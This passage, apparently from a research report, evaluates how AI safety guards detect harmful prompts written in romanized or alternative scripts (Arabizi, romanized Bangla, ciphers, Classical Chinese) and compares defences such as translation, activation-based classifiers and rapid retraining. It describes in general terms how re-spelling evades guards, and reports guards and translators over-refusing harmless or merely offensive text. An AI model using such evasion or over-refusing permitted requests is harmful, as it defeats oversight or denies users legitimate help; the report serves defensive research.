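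Bin Safi's wrapper, which decodes prompts first, roughly doubled assistants' refusals on ITRANS but hardly changed them on Arabizi. The Bangla results from Kabir and colleagues suggest how much conversion could help guards at best, because a perfect converter would restore the original Bangla-script prompts. PolyGuard and IndicGuard would then miss about half as many unsafe prompts as they do in Latin letters, but IndicGuard would flag about twice as many safe ones. Llama Guard 3 would miss slightly more unsafe prompts but flag far fewer safe ones.

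When a word is ambiguous, the system could check every possible conversion and block the message if the guard flags any of them. The number of checks grows quickly, since a message with five words like *matar* has 32 versions. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would flag at least one of the 32 about 28% of the time if the errors were independent. The versions resemble each other, so the actual rate would be lower, but still above 1%.

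### Translating into English first

Unlike conversion, translation also lets the system use an English classifier, for which there is far more training data. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this on toxic and hateful text in 17 languages. People wrote and labelled all the test texts. The study measured the chance that a system scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

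In 13 of 16 languages, translation outperformed classifiers that had not trained on the same kind of text. It did so in 12 of 16 when the comparison used a fixed classifier. Where a classifier had trained on the same kind of text, such as German posts from the same collection, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

These counts probably favour translation somewhat. For each language, the study compares the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier for the original text, and it picks both by their test scores. The translation side had more chances of a high score because there were several translators to choose from.

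The gain was larger in languages with more web text and better translation, so translating first could widen the gap between well and poorly served languages. However, in six of seven languages with little web text, a small general model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better when it judged its own English translation than when it judged the original.

A translation model with safety training may refuse to translate toxic text. The English classifier then receives the refusal, which contains nothing toxic to flag. To reduce refusals, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation examples. Refusals fell in every language, and the classifier's results improved in 11 of the 17 languages. The improvement was mostly in languages with plenty of web text, and the extra training could make detection worse in the others.

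People checked a sample of the apparent refusals and found that the retrained model had translated every text in it. But in Arabic, only 40% of the cases flagged by the refusal-detection program were real, so the drop in the measured refusal rate may partly reflect fewer false alarms. A simpler precaution would be to send the original text to a multilingual classifier whenever the translator refuses.

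The study reports results by language and doesn't separate written forms, so its results don't show whether translation helps with Arabizi or romanized Hindi. The translator would have to work out which word a spelling stands for, and it could translate *matar* as "rain" when the writer meant "airport". Detecting toxic comments is also a different task from detecting harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues came closer to testing this when they translated harmful requests from Igbo, but they didn't translate romanized ones.

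### Classifying what the assistant has already computed

An assistant has to process a message before answering it, and a small classifier can use the resulting activations. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) first looks for the layer where a sentence and its translation produce the most similar activations. It scores each layer by the average similarity between translations minus the average similarity between unrelated sentences. If translations had a similarity of 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.3, the layer would score 0.5.

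In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 57 of 81 had the highest score. The team averaged that layer's activations over all the tokens in a prompt and trained a small network to label the result harmful or harmless. They trained it on 2,800 English prompts and their translations into about half of 73 "languages" (53 natural languages and 20 ciphers or similar encodings).

The table compares accuracy on seven English test sets translated into all 73. AegisGuard is a guard from NVIDIA, here in its stricter version.

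| Guard | Languages with much web text | Languages with little web text | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard, strict | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

Five of the seven sets contain only harmful prompts, which makes these figures look better than they are. A guard that flagged everything would get 100% on those five and about 50% on the other two, for an average of roughly 86%, slightly above OmniGuard's 84.9%. On the two sets that also contain harmless text, OmniGuard scored 76.7% and 75.1%, just below PolyGuard's 78.3% and 76.5%. So OmniGuard catches more harmful prompts in poorly served languages, but there is only weak evidence that it is better at telling them from harmless ones.

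Leetspeak is the only written form covered in this report that appears on the list of 73. The natural languages include Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, but no romanized versions of them. The leetspeak result is also reported only as part of the average for the 20 ciphers. The layer scores were much lower for ciphers than for natural languages, which suggests that the model often failed to connect the encoded text with its meaning. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may miss harm in text the model doesn't understand. The classifier could therefore work on ITRANS and fail on Arabizi, much as the decode-first wrapper did.

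The method's clearest advantage is speed. Classifying one test set took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard and 410 seconds for PolyGuard, because the assistant had already done most of the computation. The method needs access to the assistant's activations, which a company running its own closed model has but a customer using that model over the internet doesn't. A new assistant model would also need a new classifier.

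### Which written forms guards have trained on

A guard can learn an unfamiliar spelling directly if its training data contains enough examples.

| Guard | Training data | Changed written forms |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 1.91 million chatbot interactions in 17 languages | no romanized Bangla |
| IndicGuard | about 25,000 examples in each of ten South Asian languages | no romanized Bangla |
| Classifier by Kabir and colleagues | 7,172 Bangla prompts | every prompt in Bangla script, Latin letters and mixed form |
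| ARISE Japanese Guardrail | 8,916 Japanese prompts | none described |
| chakoshi Fine, content filter | about 8,000 Japanese examples | none described |

*PolyGuard* (2025) presents one of the largest multilingual collections of safety examples, and newer guards reuse it. The multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0*, from November 2026, takes 1,055,192 responses from this collection, so any gaps in the written forms the collection covers carry over to the new guard.

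Training a guard on more scripts may matter more than training it on more languages. PolyGuard's 17 languages do not include Bangla, yet in Bangla script it missed only slightly more unsafe prompts than IndicGuard, which had trained on Bangla, and it flagged far fewer safe ones. Bramhecha and colleagues also tested IndicGuard on six languages it had not trained on. Its F1 scores on prompts ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali, against an average of 0.88 in the languages it had trained on. Five of the six are usually written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and the sixth, Assamese, uses nearly the same letters as Bangla. IndicGuard thus lost some accuracy on new languages in familiar scripts, but missed twice as much when a familiar language was written in Latin letters. The measures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

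Training on several forms at once doesn't seem to involve a trade-off. When Kabir and colleagues trained their classifier on all three forms instead of one, its macro-F1 was four points higher on romanized prompts and about the same on Bangla script. Combining the forms also tripled the number of training texts, which could explain part of the gain. In addition, a single program romanized both the training and the test prompts, so they followed the same spelling patterns, whereas the spelling of people who type romanized Bangla varies much more.

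Collecting real romanized messages would avoid this problem, but harmful examples are scarce, so developers often generate the text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a more reliable way to generate romanized text, used for general training data in 12 languages. A model translates an English document into the language's native script, then romanizes the translation and checks the result against the native version. Writing romanized text directly from English produced more invented content and left more words in English.

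### Japanese guards

The Japanese guards from 2026 concentrate on topics and tone. 澁谷 and 奥井 trained their guard on 811 harmful prompts from AnswerCarefully and about ten times as many safe ones. It rejected 92.9% of 198 other harmful AnswerCarefully prompts, compared with 82.3% for the same model before this training and 63.6% for GPT-5.2. They attribute the lead partly to training on AnswerCarefully's standards, which general models had not learned.

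The guard accepted 98 of 100 ordinary prompts. It labelled one of the other two as hate speech. In that prompt, a parent asks about something their daughter does and garbles the name TikTok in katakana. The garbled name may have caused the error, but one example isn't enough to establish that. Rerunning the prompt with the name spelled correctly would be an easy check.

In *chakoshi Fine*, Arai, Matsui and colleagues (2026) build a guard from five separate filters, including a keyword list, a detector for attempts to override instructions and a content filter. They translated English safety examples freely instead of word for word and had a language model write more. On a Japanese version of XSTest, the content filter had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best of three commercial services. The team also had 120 people do office tasks with a chatbot, half of them with the guard.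 Both groups got 94% of the tasks right, and the guard's false positive rate was 2%.

None of these results compares kanji, kana and Latin letters. Ordinary Japanese training text contains some variation in script, such as both りんご and リンゴ for "apple", so the guards should handle common alternatives better than a message written entirely in hiragana. This is hard to confirm without suitable test data. Arai, Matsui and colleagues (2025) say in *chakoshi*, an earlier paper on the same product, that no appropriate Japanese dataset exists for measuring false positives and misses in real use.

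### Updating a guard from the messages it misses

Any fixed training set goes out of date. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor has been updating since April 2026 from failures in live traffic. Each update works as follows:

1. Security staff confirm a new kind of failure and supply at least 30 examples.
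2. Language models write about 4,000 similar training examples, half harmful and half harmless.
3. The system checks the labels, keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and keeps only some of the easy ones.
4. It trains a new guard on these and on the examples kept from earlier updates.
5. It releases the new guard if the F1 score on the new problem is at least 95 out of 100 and no earlier problem has got worse by more than five points.

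An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

The first update dealt with harmful requests in Classical Chinese. This is a change of style rather than script, so the case tests only the updating method. The F1 score rose from 72.7 to 96.7 and was still 96.2 after five more updates. Half of the new examples were harmless Classical Chinese, so the guard couldn't score well by flagging everything written in that style.

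The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. The test set had 1,039 harmful messages and 898 harmless ones, and a guard that flagged every message would have scored 69.8, nearly as much as the old version. The test also draws on messages the old guard had got wrong, which puts that guard at a disadvantage. Qwen3Guard-8B, a larger existing guard, scored 93.4 without any update. The evidence of improvement is more convincing on a separate set of 500 harmful Classical Chinese requests. Judging from the F1 scores, the old guard caught about 60% of them, the updated guard about 89% and Qwen3Guard-8B about 44%.

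Ming and colleagues give false positive rates for gambling and role-play but not for Classical Chinese. The new guard's F1 score of 96.7 on Classical Chinese limits how high that rate can be. If the guard caught every harmful message, it would have wrongly flagged about 72 harmless messages, or 8% of them. The true rate is probably lower, since some of the errors are likely to be misses.

In its first two months, the system solved 14 of 15 new problems. The exception was a set of requests in a language with little training data. Two rounds failed because the models that write the training examples were weak in that language, and staff had to take over. Arabizi could cause the same difficulty, because some of the synthetic prompts in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* were unnatural or invalid.

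### Errors, delay and false positives

Conversion and translation can both pass mistakes on to the guard. Suppose a converter gets the decisive word right in 85% of harmful messages and the guard catches 90% of those. If the guard misses the other 15% because they now look harmless, the system catches 76.5% overall. Having the guard also check the original text can recover some of that 15%, but adds false positives. Adding Pinyin beside disguised Chinese text helped GPT-4o catch more offensive comments, and has the advantage of keeping the original characters in the input.

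A conversion table fails on any spelling it doesn't list, while a trained model may recognize a new spelling if it is close to those it was trained on. An update within 24 hours is fast for a company, but someone whose message was just blocked can try another spelling in seconds.

Extra steps also take time. A translator, for example, has to finish before the classifier can start. In the *chakoshi Fine* trial, the filters caused no noticeable slowdown (people with the guard averaged 117 seconds per task, and those without it 128), but that system doesn't translate messages.

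A guard that recognises more spellings of a word will also flag more harmless uses of it. Few studies of the defences here measure this separately for each written form. Kabir and colleagues report it for Bangla, and *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* reports refusals of harmless Arabizi after safety training. The translation study and OmniGuard give overall scores that combine false positives and false negatives, and each Japanese guard has a single false positive rate for ordinary text.

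In the Bangla experiment, romanization raised the six language models' false positive rate on the templated product complaints from 0.2% to 1.0%. On the other safe prompts, the rate rose from about 4% to 6%, judging by the published averages. PolyGuard and IndicGuard also blocked up to 63% of the merely offensive prompts, which an assistant should have answered.
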